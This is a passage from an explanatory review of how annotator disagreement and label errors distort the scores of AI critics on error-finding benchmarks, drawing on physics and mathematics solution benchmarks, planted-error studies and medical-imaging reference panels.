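### Agreeing on an error but not on the step

CELS reviewers judged each sentence separately, but many benchmarks ask for the first step at which a solution goes wrong. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured how much harder it is to find that step. They collected 237 numbered solutions by three AI models to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. After training on nine worked examples, six annotators independently reviewed 18 solutions in a pilot meant to settle the annotation rules.

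In the main study, physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 annotated all of them, and GPT-5.5 argued against its conclusions. The table compares pairs of annotators in the pilot with the physicists and AI models in the main study.

| Point of agreement | Pilot annotators | Physicists and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 93.0% | 95.6% |
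| Whether the reasoning contains an error | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| The exact step of the first error | 43.4% | 51.4% |
| The step of the first error, give or take one | 64.3% | – |

The pilot's 18 solutions covered only six questions, so the exact percentages could easily differ in another sample, but the drop between the second and third rows is too large to dismiss. Counting choices one step apart as agreement removes just over a third of the disagreement about location. In the rest, the annotators' choices were at least two steps apart, so they were probably looking at different problems.

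The 51.4% exact-match rate in the main study is well above the 15.1% expected if the steps had been chosen at random, but it appears to rest on few solutions. Yeadon and colleagues mention 19 solutions for which the physicist, the AI models and the final label all gave the same step. If those are all the exact matches, the physicist and the final label both named a step in only 37 solutions. They disagreed about whether there was an error in 36 others, which makes positive agreement about 67% (74/110). If a match also requires the same step, agreement falls to 35% (38/110). A critic as good as these physicists could therefore score from 35% to 67% against the AI models' labels, depending on whether it must also name the same step.

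The main study provides little evidence of how often two physicists would agree, because nearly every solution had only one human annotator. The lead author resolved conflicts between the physicists and the AI models without seeing which side had proposed which label, and set 42 of the 237 labels this way. The pilot annotators had also classified each error by type and rated the solution's coherence. Yeadon and colleagues dropped both questions because about three-quarters of the errors fell into two categories and 92% of the coherence ratings were identical.

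They also found that 16 of the 99 benchmark questions they examined closely had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue, for example, depended on the maximum number of load cycles, for which both one million and ten million are standard choices. An annotator who trusted the reference answer would look for an error in a solution that used the other value, and might well mark one.

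### Unanimity in mathematics

The annotators for *ProcessBench* were mathematicians with doctoral-level training who had passed an entrance test, but many competition problems were hard even for them. They hesitated over the labels when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so *ProcessBench* gave them the reference solutions.

Three annotators labelled each solution. If they did not all agree, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three people had given the same label. The table shows how often the first three were unanimous on the solutions in the final benchmark.

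| Source of the problems | Unanimous on flawed solutions | Unanimous on sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary-school problems) | 67% | 96% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 59% | 92% |
| OlympiadBench | 53% | 85% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 48% | 80% |

Across all four sources, the first three annotators were unanimous on 54% of the flawed solutions and 88% of the sound ones. To be unanimous on a flawed solution, they had to choose the same step as well as agree that there was an error. The published figures don't separate disagreement over whether there was an error from disagreement over the step, but the physics results suggest that disagreement over the step accounts for much of the gap.

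These percentages also exclude the worst disagreements. The builders discarded about 30% of all solutions, nearly always because no three of the five annotators agreed. If those solutions are included, the first three annotators were unanimous on only about 46%. The discarded solutions were probably harder on average, so the benchmark contains fewer of the ambiguous cases that a critic would encounter in practice.

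The builders also removed solutions whose final answer did not match the reference but in which the annotators found no mistake. These made up less than 1% of cases, which is surprisingly low given that Yeadon and colleagues found faulty reference answers to 16% of their physics questions. The mathematical reference answers may be more reliable. Hindsight may also have led annotators who knew the reference answer to find a step to blame.

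Annotators of coding agents, AI systems that carry out a programming task over many steps, also agree more easily about some defects than others. In *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers checked 200 agent runs for 11 types of defect. They agreed on 83% of judgments (kappa 0.65), and a third reviewer settled the rest. Agreement was highest, at 89%, for pointless repetition of a step, which a reviewer can see by comparing two actions. It was lowest, at 74%, for tools that the agent had trouble discovering or using, where the reviewer has to imagine what the agent should have done. The chart reviewers who looked for harm from omitted treatment had the same difficulty. The *ProcCtrlBench* reviewers judged only whether each defect occurred somewhere in the run, so they would presumably have agreed less often on where it occurred.

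### Why the first error is hard to place

In some solutions, the first error is obvious. One *ProcessBench* problem is to find the angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). This is false because the sign changes, and every later step depends on it. The next step correctly applies a different rule to the wrong value. Experts could disagree about whether a valid deduction from a false premise is itself wrong, which is why benchmark tasks are usually limited to finding the first error.

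Asking for the first error makes the label depend on small slips. Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators an example solution in which an object falls from a height of 2R in step 2, although the height in the problem is R. A separate mistake in step 7 determines the final answer. Under their rules, the first error is in step 2, but an annotator who works backwards from the wrong answer may mark step 7 and never notice the earlier slip.

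Suppose two experts always mark the serious error in step 7, and each has a 30% chance of also marking a slip in step 2. They will name the same first error only 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²), even though they agree about the serious one. They disagree about whether the earlier slip exists or counts, but this looks like disagreement about location. This may be why so many of the pilot annotators' choices were more than one step apart.

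Exploratory steps caused the most disagreement in the physics pilot. A model may try a method, find it doesn't work and move on. Yeadon and colleagues decided that trying an unsuitable method is not an error, but making a false statement while trying it is, even if the model later corrects the statement. An exam marker might reasonably ignore a mistake that the student already corrected.

This choice affects whether some solutions count as flawed. In the final labels, 24 solutions had a correct answer but an error in the reasoning. In eight, the model made the error while exploring or later repaired it. Seven contained a false side remark, and seven contained a slip in calculation or algebra that didn't affect the answer. Only two had a serious gap in the argument for the answer. An annotator looking for errors that undermine the conclusion might have marked the other 22 as correct. The lead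 author had to decide the label in 16 of the 24 cases, compared with 26 of the other 213.

Benchmarks also differ on whether missing justification counts as an error. *ProcessBench* counts a step as wrong if it leaves out a justification that the solution needs. The physics rules don't count an omission as an error unless the claim itself is false. Suppose step 4 of a solution states a formula without deriving it, and step 5 uses the formula where it doesn't apply. An annotator following the *ProcessBench* rules could mark step 4, while one following the physics rules would mark step 5. How much justification a solution needs is also a matter of taste, since a specialist may find a claim obvious that another mathematician wants to see proved.

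Other flaws don't belong to any single step. A proof might define a function only for positive numbers in step 2 and apply it to a negative number in step 6. Neither step is wrong on its own, and a reviewer could suggest changing either. Programs have the same problem. McAleese and colleagues noted that complex bugs can be spread over many lines and may be hard to locate or explain, but they did not study such bugs. A benchmark that asks for one location forces even careful experts to choose arbitrarily between several reasonable ones.

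Agreement on the exact step also depends on how long the steps are. Two experts who place an error in neighbouring sentences will agree if both sentences are in one step and disagree if they are in two, so exact-step agreement in one benchmark is not directly comparable with that in another. *ProcessBench* used a model to divide every solution again into complete steps, because the models that wrote the solutions sometimes produced many short fragments and sometimes long paragraphs. The flawed solutions then averaged between five and nine steps, depending on the source. The flawed physics solutions were longer, with a median of 10 steps if the final answer was right and 12.5 if it was wrong.

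### What planting errors solves

Planting an error seems to avoid these problems, because whoever plants it knows what it is. In the 2024 CriticGPT experiments, the contractors who inserted bugs also wrote descriptions of them. Two raters comparing the same pair of critiques agreed considerably more when the code contained a planted bug and they had its description. They often disagreed about which critique was better when the code was ordinary, low-rated code with no bug description. McAleese and colleagues suspected that this disagreement also weakened training, since critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse.

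The planted bugs were also more severe, which may have improved agreement because it is easier to prefer the critique that catches a serious bug. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the description. But raters who know the bug can answer the more precise question of whether the critique mentions it.

Even that question can cause disagreement when the work is long. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to insert errors into 713 copies of machine-learning papers. Each error was meant to invalidate one of the paper's main claims. Five AI critics then looked for the errors, and each could return up to ten passages from the paper.

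For 29 of the papers, two machine-learning researchers checked whether each critic had found the planted error. They agreed that it had in 63 cases and that it had not in 190, and they disagreed in the remaining 32 of 285 (11%). Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73, and positive agreement was 80% (126/158). In a third of the cases where at least one researcher thought the critic had found the error, the other disagreed. Both researchers already knew what the error was, so they were disagreeing about whether the critic's report matched it. This would add to any disagreement about the labels themselves.

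Xi and colleagues also compared their automatic scoring with the researchers' judgments and found an alpha of 0.93. The comparison covered only the 253 cases on which the researchers had agreed, so it doesn't show how the automatic scoring handles difficult cases.

An insertion meant to plant an error does not always create one. When people checked a sample of the insertions, they accepted 53 of the 59 by Gemini and 57 of the 59 by GPT-5. The others only restated an assumption or pointed out a limitation that the paper already had. At those rates, about 55 of the 713 planted errors would not be errors. The two researchers who reviewed the smaller sample agreed on the validity of all 58 insertions, but only one was invalid, so they had little opportunity to disagree.

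The location of a planted error can also be uncertain. For GPQA Diamond Plus, Recchia and colleagues asked the experts to make sure each flawed solution had a clear first error that other specialists would recognise. They then showed a model both the correct solution and the flawed one, labelled as such, and asked it to find the first error. Its answer matched the expert's in 73.8% of cases, compared with 92.6% for Modified TheoremQA. The model may have made mistakes, so these figures don't measure human agreement. But Recchia and colleagues point out that reasonable people could also disagree, for instance over whether an early statement is false or merely misleading.

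In *FLAWS*, one error could affect several passages. For example, changing an algorithm's stated goal may also make a later claim about its running time false. Xi and colleagues had a model list all the affected passages and gave a critic credit for finding any of them. This avoids choosing one location arbitrarily, but it is lenient, because a critic could earn credit by quoting enough of an affected passage even if it was wrong about what the error was.

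### What planted errors leave out

Planted errors are more certain but less realistic than naturally occurring ones. Of the 24 physics solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, only two had a serious gap in the main argument, whereas every error in *FLAWS* was meant to invalidate a central claim. A critic's performance on one kind of error may therefore not carry over to the other.

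The way researchers select planted errors also affects how hard they are to find. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Xi and colleagues removed errors that seemed too easy, including any that the model that planted them could find again. Only 1,560 of the 4,025 errors that Gemini planted and 632 of the 9,154 that GPT-5 planted remained. Recall on the remaining errors therefore probably understates the share of planted errors a critic would find without this filtering, and it is an even weaker guide to the share of natural errors the critic would find.

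Unlabelled real errors are a further problem. Xi and colleagues used papers accepted at a major machine-learning conference partly because peer review should have removed some existing mistakes. They acknowledged that a critic might still lose credit by reporting a genuine mistake instead of the planted one. The limit of ten passages makes this more likely, because each genuine mistake reported takes up a place that could have gone to the planted error. Raising the limit would help with recall, but before calculating precision, someone would have to decide which of the extra reports were genuine, usually an expert reading the paper without a known error to look for.

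## How errors in the labels change a critic's score

A critic loses marks whenever it disagrees with the annotators, even if the critic is right. How much it loses depends on how often the critic and the annotators are wrong, and above all on whether they make the same mistakes.

### Measured scores and true scores

Suppose every item, such as a step in a proof, is either flawed or sound, and the annotators and the critic each flag it or pass it. Let

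- π = the share of items that are really flawed
- h = the share of flawed items that the critic flags (its true recall)
- f = the share of sound items that the critic flags
- s = the share of flawed items that the annotators flag
- e = the share of sound items that the annotators flag

Assume for now that the mistakes are independent. Among flawed items, the critic is then as likely to flag one that the annotators missed as one that they caught, and its false alarms are no more likely to fall on items that the annotators also wrongly flagged. The shares of all items flagged are

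- by the annotators: L = πs + (1 − π)e
- by the critic: C = πh + (1 − π)f
- by both: B = πhs + (1 − π)fe

Measured recall is B/L, and measured precision is B/C. The critic's true precision, P, is πh/C. A correct report matches a label with probability s and a false report matches one with probability e, so measured precision also equals Ps + (1 − P)e.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 items are flawed, and the annotators flag 70% of the flawed items (210) and 5% of the sound ones (35), or 245 in all. A perfect critic flags all 300 flawed items, of which 210 match a label. Its measured precision is 210/300, or 70%, and its recall is 210/245, or 86%. The 90 flawed items the annotators missed count as false alarms, and the 35 sound items they flagged count as misses. A critic that copies the annotators scores 100% on both measures, although it finds only 70% of the flawed items and is wrong about 14% of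 the items it flags.

These error rates are plausible for real experts. Two such annotators working independently would have a positive agreement of 61%, between the 57% for Forster's chart reviewers and the 68% for the chest radiologists.

The problem is worse when flaws are rare. If only 3% of items are flawed and the annotators' error rates stay the same, most of the items they flag are sound, and a perfect critic's measured recall drops to 30%. This could easily happen in a benchmark that requires a verdict on every sentence of a mostly correct paper.

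Label errors can lower a critic's measured recall while raising its measured precision. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) simulated a classifier that is right about 80% of positive and 80% of negative cases, and tested it against reference labels that are right about 90% of each. If 10% of cases are positive and the mistakes are independent, the formulas above show measured recall falling from 80% to 50%. Precision rises slightly, from 31% to 35%, because some of the classifier's false alarms match cases wrongly labeled positive.

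### When a better critic scores lower

As long as the mistakes are independent, a critic that catches more flaws and raises fewer false alarms will get a higher F1. (The exception is a critic whose measured F1 is below 2e, which is 10% in the example.) But a better critic may not get a higher F1 if it shares the annotators' mistakes. The table shows a critic on the same 1,000 items as it first learns to imitate the annotators and then starts to correct them.

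| Critic | True F1 | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a random half of what the annotators flagged | 50% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Flags exactly what they flagged | 77% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Corrects half of their mistakes | 89% | 83% | 93% | 88% |
| Corrects all of their mistakes | 100% | 70% | 86% | 77% |

A critic scores highest when it imitates the annotators perfectly, including their mistakes, and any further improvement in its accuracy lowers its score. A developer who used this benchmark to choose between versions of a critic would reject the better ones. The risk is greatest if the critic was trained on labels from the same annotators, or from others with the same training and instructions.

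If a critic tends to miss the same errors as the annotators, its measured recall can be too high, even when the overlap is only partial. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example of a test that detects 80% of infections, compared with a reference test that detects only half of them and never gives a false positive. If the two tests miss infections independently, the measured sensitivity (recall) is the correct 80%. If their results in infected patients have a correlation of 0.4, it rises to 96%, although the test still detects 80% of infections.

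Foody also simulated a classifier with 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, and scored it against reference labels with 30% errors. If the classifier is also wrong on every mislabeled case, it disagrees with the labels on only 20% of cases and appears to be 80% accurate.

Critics and annotators can make the same mistakes without copying each other, because they have the same information. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviews 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, experts made the labels by reading the same images as the AI. In one set of comparisons with tissue samples, readers of ordinary dental X-rays found only 27% of the disease. If an AI system reproduced such readings with a measured sensitivity of 90%, it would find about 26% of the disease. The review presents this as a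 scenario, not an estimate for any real system, because an AI might also see things the readers missed.

Hiding the AI's output from the readers would not solve this problem, because the disease still wouldn't be visible on the X-ray. Similarly, if a paper cites a source that doesn't support its claim, a critic and an annotator who read only the paper will probably both miss the error. An annotator who looks up the source could find it.

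### What agreement reveals about accuracy

Benchmark builders rarely know s and e, but they often know how much their annotators agree. Suppose two annotators each give the right verdict with probability p and make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)², and p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

if they do better than chance. With 80% agreement, each is right about 89% of the time. A majority of three such annotators is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 96%.

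A majority vote helps less with missed flaws than with false alarms if annotators miss flaws more often than they raise false alarms. If three independent annotators each caught 70% of flaws and wrongly flagged 5% of sound items, the rates from the earlier example, their majority vote would catch 78% of flaws and wrongly flag 0.7% of sound items. A perfect critic scored against those majority labels would have 98% recall but still only 78% precision.

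The independence assumption matters even more here. Suppose all annotators are wrong about the same 20% of items, perhaps because they learned the same incorrect rule, and err independently on the rest. Two of them could still agree 80% of the time, but each would be right only 68% of the time. A majority of three would be right 75% of the time, compared with 96% if all their errors were independent. Such overlap occurs in practice, as with the radiologists who tended to miss the same lung nodules.

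If two annotators agree on 80% of items, their average accuracy could be anything from 10% to 90% unless we assume something about their shared mistakes. Exactly one of them is right on each item where they disagree, but they could both be right or both be wrong on any item where they agree.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, replace the assumption that annotators err independently with a weaker one, that an annotator is no less likely to be right when another is right. Under this assumption, the accuracy of two equally accurate annotators is at most the square root of their agreement rate, or 89.4% if they agree 80% of the time. Their real accuracy can be far below this limit if they share mistakes.

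### Choosing the right step

For benchmarks that ask for the first wrong step, the items are whole solutions, and an exact match requires both that the critic flags the solution and that it names the labelled step. If one expert flags a solution,

chance of an exact match = chance that the other expert flags it × chance that both then name the same step

The first factor is existence agreement (positive agreement, if the experts flag equally often), and the second is location agreement. In the physics study, they were about 67% and 51%, which multiply to 35%.

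The multiplication is exact if the second factor comes only from solutions that both experts flagged. If the figures come from different datasets, we must also assume that errors are equally hard to locate in both. Predicting a critic's score this way also assumes that the critic's mistakes resemble a second expert's.

A perfect critic can score higher than a second expert. Suppose the error rates are the same as before, and two annotators who correctly flag the same 10-step solution name the same step half the time. If each annotator names the right step with probability m, and wrong choices are independent and spread evenly over the other nine steps, then m² + (1 − m)²/9 = 0.5, which gives m = 0.7. The table shows the F1 that a second annotator and a perfect critic would get against one annotator's labels.

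| Scored against one annotator | F1 for noticing a flaw | F1 for naming the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 61% | 30% |
| Perfect critic | 77% | 54% |

In this calculation, a critic that never makes a mistake would get an exact-match score of only 54%. The calculation also assumes that each flawed solution has one correct first wrong step, and that the annotators' ability to find that step doesn't depend on how easily they noticed the flaw. Flaws that are hard to notice may also be hard to locate, so annotators may agree on the location less often in other flawed solutions than in the ones they both flagged.

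Annotators' wrong choices probably also cluster instead of spreading evenly across steps. If everyone who misses the right step picks the same neighbouring one, 50% agreement on location means each annotator is right only half the time. The perfect critic's exact-match F1 then falls to 39%.

### Random and systematic errors

Random label errors mostly make critics look more alike. If a share r of the labels is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the critic's mistakes,

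measured accuracy = r + (1 − 2r) × true accuracy

If 10% of the labels are wrong, critics with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 82% and 74%. Their order is unchanged, but the gap shrinks from ten points to eight. If half the labels were wrong, both critics would score 50%.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of compression in CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. Five radiologists labelled 500 X-rays, and their majority vote served as the reference for scoring three other radiologists and several AI models. One task was to spot medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers. When the five were unanimous, the other radiologists had an F1 of 0.98 and led GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 by more than 22 points. When the five split three to two, the other radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72, while the models stayed at about 0.76. The models' higher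 score on the split X-rays does not mean they were better than the radiologists, who were often marked wrong for disagreeing with a majority that one changed vote would have reversed.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of expert agreement. This makes real gaps easier to see, but items on which the experts all agree may also be easier for other reasons, and the experts may all have made the same mistake.

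Label errors also add less uncertainty to comparisons between critics than you might expect from their number, because every critic is scored against the same labels. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), which tests whether models can write code with a specified running time or memory use, estimates that about 16% of its labels are wrong. A wrong label tends to lower every model's score, so much of its effect cancels when two models are compared. Treating the label errors as if each model had its own set overstated the random variation in the difference between two models' scores by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0.

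Systematic errors don't cancel in this way if they favour one critic. Suppose the 90 flaws that the annotators missed in the first example are all unjustified steps, which these annotators never count as errors. A critic that finds the other 210 flaws, ignores unjustified steps and raises no false alarms has a measured F1 of 92%, compared with 77% for a perfect critic. Using a larger benchmark or more annotators with the same habit wouldn't correct this ranking.

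*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated comparisons between two medical tests and found strong bias in the estimated difference between their sensitivities or specificities only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference test's and the other's were not. If two critics are equally prone to miss the errors that annotators miss, both scores will be too high, but the ranking may still be correct. The ranking is more likely to be wrong when one critic was trained on annotators' judgments and the other works differently, for example by running code or checking a formal proof.

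Image classifiers may illustrate how label errors affect critics' scores. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) re-scored 34 models on images from the ImageNet benchmark whose labels people had corrected. The models' rankings on these images changed drastically, and smaller models tended to overtake larger ones. One plausible reason is that larger models had learned more of the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. All of these images had been mislabelled, so the effect on a whole benchmark would be much smaller.

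### Correcting a score

If s and e are known and mistakes are independent, the formulas can be turned round:

- true precision = (measured precision − e) / (s − e)
- true recall = (B − eC) / (L − e)

For the perfect critic in the first example, precision is (0.70 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), and recall is (0.21 − 0.05 × 0.30)/(0.245 − 0.05). Both equal 100%.

The correction can be large. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) re-analysed a study of a cell test for precancerous changes in patients with HIV. The reference was a biopsy, assumed to have 74% sensitivity and 91% specificity. The cell test's sensitivity was 65% when the biopsy was treated as correct, 89% after a correction equivalent to the recall formula above, and 50% after a different correction. In simulations with independent errors, the first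 correction was accurate and the second was not. Both failed when the errors were substantially correlated.

For the critic that copies the annotators, the formulas give a precision of 146% and a recall of 119%. Such impossible values are a warning that the assumptions are wrong, although Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that they can also arise by chance when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of cases are positive. Moderate overlap is harder to detect because the results can look reasonable. For example, if a critic has a true recall of 60% and precision of 72%, and its catches have a correlation of only 0.22 with the annotators' catches among flawed items, the "corrected" figures are 68% and 81%.

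Estimating s and e is difficult too. Planted errors could show how often annotators catch a flaw, but only for flaws of the planted kind. The formulas also divide by s − e, which multiplies any error in measured precision by about 1.5 when s − e is 0.65 and by 5 when it is 0.2.

The same correction has become popular for another source of error in critics' scores, the AI model that judges whether an answer is correct or whether a critic's report matches a label. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates on a sample that people have labelled, then adjusting the score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that estimating the rates once and using them for every model can reverse a comparison between models.

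Suppose critic A actually finds 60% of the labelled flaws and critic B finds 65%. The judge recognises 90% of A's correct reports but only 80% of B's, because B's are terser. It also wrongly gives each critic credit for 10% of the flaws that critic missed. A therefore scores 58% and B scores 55.5%. If both scores are corrected using the judge's error rates for A, A gets 60% and B gets 57%, so the worse critic still appears to be ahead.

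Fiedler found a real reversal when comparing two models on biology questions. For one judge, the equivalent of s − e was 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 and 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5. On mathematics questions, the same judge's figures were 0.64 and 0.67, so a shared correction was much safer. Fiedler advises checking the judge separately on each model's answers, which reduces the savings from using one calibration sample.

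Another option is to drop the independence assumption and report a range. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) develops this approach for medical tests. In the first example, suppose researchers know the rate of flaws and the annotators' error rates, but not which labels are wrong. The perfect critic flagged 210 labelled items and 90 unlabelled ones. At most 35 of the labelled items are sound, so the critic found at least 175 of the 300 flaws, and its true recall is between 58% and 100%. The copying critic's recall must be exactly 70%, which falls within that range, so the researchers couldn't tell which critic finds more flaws.

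### Estimating error rates from the votes alone

Latent-class models, such as the one Forster and colleagues used for chart reviews, estimate annotators' error rates without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a widely known version for medical records. It starts with a guess about each item, such as the share of annotators who flagged it. It uses these guesses to calculate a provisional error rate for each annotator, then improves the guesses by giving more weight to reliable annotators. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

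Two annotators labeling one set of items don't provide enough information to estimate their error rates. Walter and Irwig (1988) explain why in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. With R annotators, there are 2R + 1 unknowns: two error rates for each annotator and the share of flawed items. The possible patterns of votes provide 2ᴿ − 1 independent frequencies. Two annotators therefore give three frequencies for five unknowns, while three annotators give seven frequencies for seven unknowns. Three is the minimum without further assumptions, but it leaves no extra frequencies for testing whether the model fits.

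Their main example has three readers who independently checked chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, if the majority is right | 15% | 25% | 16% |
| Missed, according to the latent-class model | 24% | 36% | 25% |

The majority figures are lower because they exclude any case that two or three readers missed. At the model's error rates, the majority would miss about 19% of real cases. The estimates are uncertain, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. Readers 1 and 3 also agreed with each other more than with reader 2. In the model, this counts as evidence that they are more accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that the two might instead share mistakes.

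Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough to estimate the error rates of both if researchers give both tests to two populations with different rates of disease. The method assumes that each test's error rates are the same in both populations and that the tests err independently. They applied it to two tuberculosis skin tests, in a school district with an estimated infection rate of 3% and a sanatorium with an estimated rate of 72%. The estimated miss rates were 3.4% and 3.1%, compared with 3.0% and 3.3% in a separate group of patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis.

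For AI critics, the two populations might be solutions by a weak model and solutions by a strong one. But annotators probably miss more of the strong model's errors, which are likely to be subtler, so the assumption that error rates are constant across the two populations would fail. Splitting solutions by whether the final answer is right has a similar problem, because annotators who know the answer may look harder for errors in solutions that got it wrong.

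Shared mistakes remain the main weakness of all these methods. Newer latent-class models allow for them, but the analyst has to choose a form for the overlap between mistakes. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that with ten or fewer tests, the data can rarely distinguish between two common forms, even though they give substantially different accuracy estimates. Annotators take the place of tests here, and few benchmarks have even five per item. The review suggests getting a definitive answer for some cases, which for AI-written work could mean running the code or checking a proof formally.

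A latent-class model can still be better than trusting a single set of labels. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but treating an imperfect test as perfect was much worse.

### Why human agreement is not an upper limit

A perfect critic can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other, because the critic adds no mistakes of its own. If two independent experts are each right 89% of the time, they agree with each other 80% of the time, but a perfect critic agrees with each of them 89% of the time. Agreement between experts is therefore not the highest score a model can reach, though researchers often treat it that way. Borgohain and Mariathas, for example, say that physicians' disagreement sets a structural ceiling on performance in HealthBench.

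The same is true if there is no right answer and experts differ. Suppose 60% of experts would flag a certain kind of step and 40% would accept it. Two randomly chosen experts agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a critic that always flags such steps agrees with a random expert 60% of the time.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. They simulated annotators who labelled items partly at random, then trained a simple model on those labels. The model had an average F1 of 0.67 against each annotator, compared with 0.58 between the annotators, because it had learned the pattern behind the labels without reproducing the noise. Further simulations showed that a model could fall below human agreement if it lacked information that the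 annotators used. The paper also cites an earlier survey that found 20 real systems, in six papers, with scores above human agreement.

A critic that exceeds human agreement may be more accurate than the experts, or it may have learned mistakes that they share. It must be more accurate if everyone's mistakes are independent and experts are right more often than not. More generally, Xu and colleagues state that a model's score against the labels is a lower limit on its true accuracy if, on items where the label is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to make the same mistake. The copying critic fails this condition because it repeats every wrong label, so its measured accuracy is 100% but its true accuracy is 87.5%. Checking the condition requires finding out which labels are wrong.

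Researchers can rule out some kinds of imitation by scoring the critic against expert A's labels, scoring expert B against the same labels, and then swapping the experts' roles. In the first example, a critic that copies A's mistakes would have an F1 of 100% against A but only 61% against B, the same score A gets against B. A perfect critic would have 77% against both. If the critic was trained on A's or B's labels, a third expert whose labels were not used in training would make the comparison fairer. But if all the experts learned the same wrong rule, a critic that also follows it will score well against each of them. To detect that, researchers need an expert with different training or a check that doesn't depend on expert judgment.

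## How scores move when the expert labels are changed

Several teams have scored the same people or software against more than one set of expert labels. Changing the labels can raise or lower every score, and it can also change which detector scores highest. A developer choosing between two critics can tolerate a change that moves both scores together, but a change in their ranking could lead to the wrong choice.

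### Lung nodules under different panels

*Assessment of Radiologist Performance in the Detection of Lung Nodules* (Armato et al., 2009) tested how much a radiologist's score depends on which panel of radiologists defines the correct answers. Four chest radiologists independently marked nodules of at least 3 mm on 25 CT scans. The researchers used the marks of two or three radiologists to define the true nodules, scored the others against them, and repeated this with other combinations. Depending on how the panel was formed, the number of "true" nodules ranged from 15 to 89, the radiologists' average recall from 51.0% to 83.2%, and their false alarms from 0.33 to 1.39 per scan.

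The marks were the same throughout. The blinded marks on the first 30 LIDC scans show how a panel's rule can produce such a spread. All four radiologists agreed on only 24 of the 71 larger nodules. The table uses those counts to score an average radiologist against the other three.

| A nodule counts if marked by | Average number of nodules | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the other three | 64 | 53% | 82% | 64% |
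| At least two of the other three | 35 | 76% | 64% | 70% |
| All of the other three | 25 | 97% | 59% | 73% |

A strict panel rule raises recall because it leaves only the obvious nodules, which nearly everyone finds, but it lowers precision because it turns many reasonable marks into false alarms. A lenient rule does the opposite. F1 changes less than recall because the two effects partly cancel. Depending on the rule, a developer could truthfully report that the same radiologist finds 53% or 97% of nodules, so a recall figure means little if the rule isn't reported with it.

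According to Diagnostic Imaging's *NCI consortium proposes standardized lung interpretation CAD truth assessment*, Armato thought the most important result was that the truth depends on who provides it and how they reach it. The 2009 figures are averages across radiologists, so they don't show whether the radiologists who scored better under one panel also scored better under another.

### When the winner changes

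An older study did find changes in ranking. Revesz, Kundel and Bonitatibus (1983) compared three methods of taking ordinary chest X-rays, using a committee of readers to decide what each patient's images showed. They combined the committee's opinions into a single answer in four ways: majority rule, consensus, expert review and feedback review. Dodd, Wagner and colleagues (2004) report in *Assessment Methodologies and Statistical Issues for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Lung Nodules* that any of the three X-ray methods could beat the other two, depending on the rule used, and generally with statistical significance.

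Three contradictory conclusions could each be statistically significant because a standard test assumes the committee's answer is correct and allows only for chance differences between patients or readers. It can't show whether a different committee, or a different rule for the same committee, would have favoured another method. Dodd and colleagues recommended repeating an analysis under several definitions of truth, and suggested that resampling the committee's members might help measure the extra uncertainty.

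In *Gold standards and expert panels*, Miller, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2004) compared how well 15 readers found lung nodules in 90 cases with and without detection software. The main analysis counted a finding only if all three members of an expert panel thought it needed further action. The researchers then repeated the analysis with other rules and with new panels of one, two or three members picked at random. Each change moved the scores with and without the software by similar amounts, so the comparison between them held.

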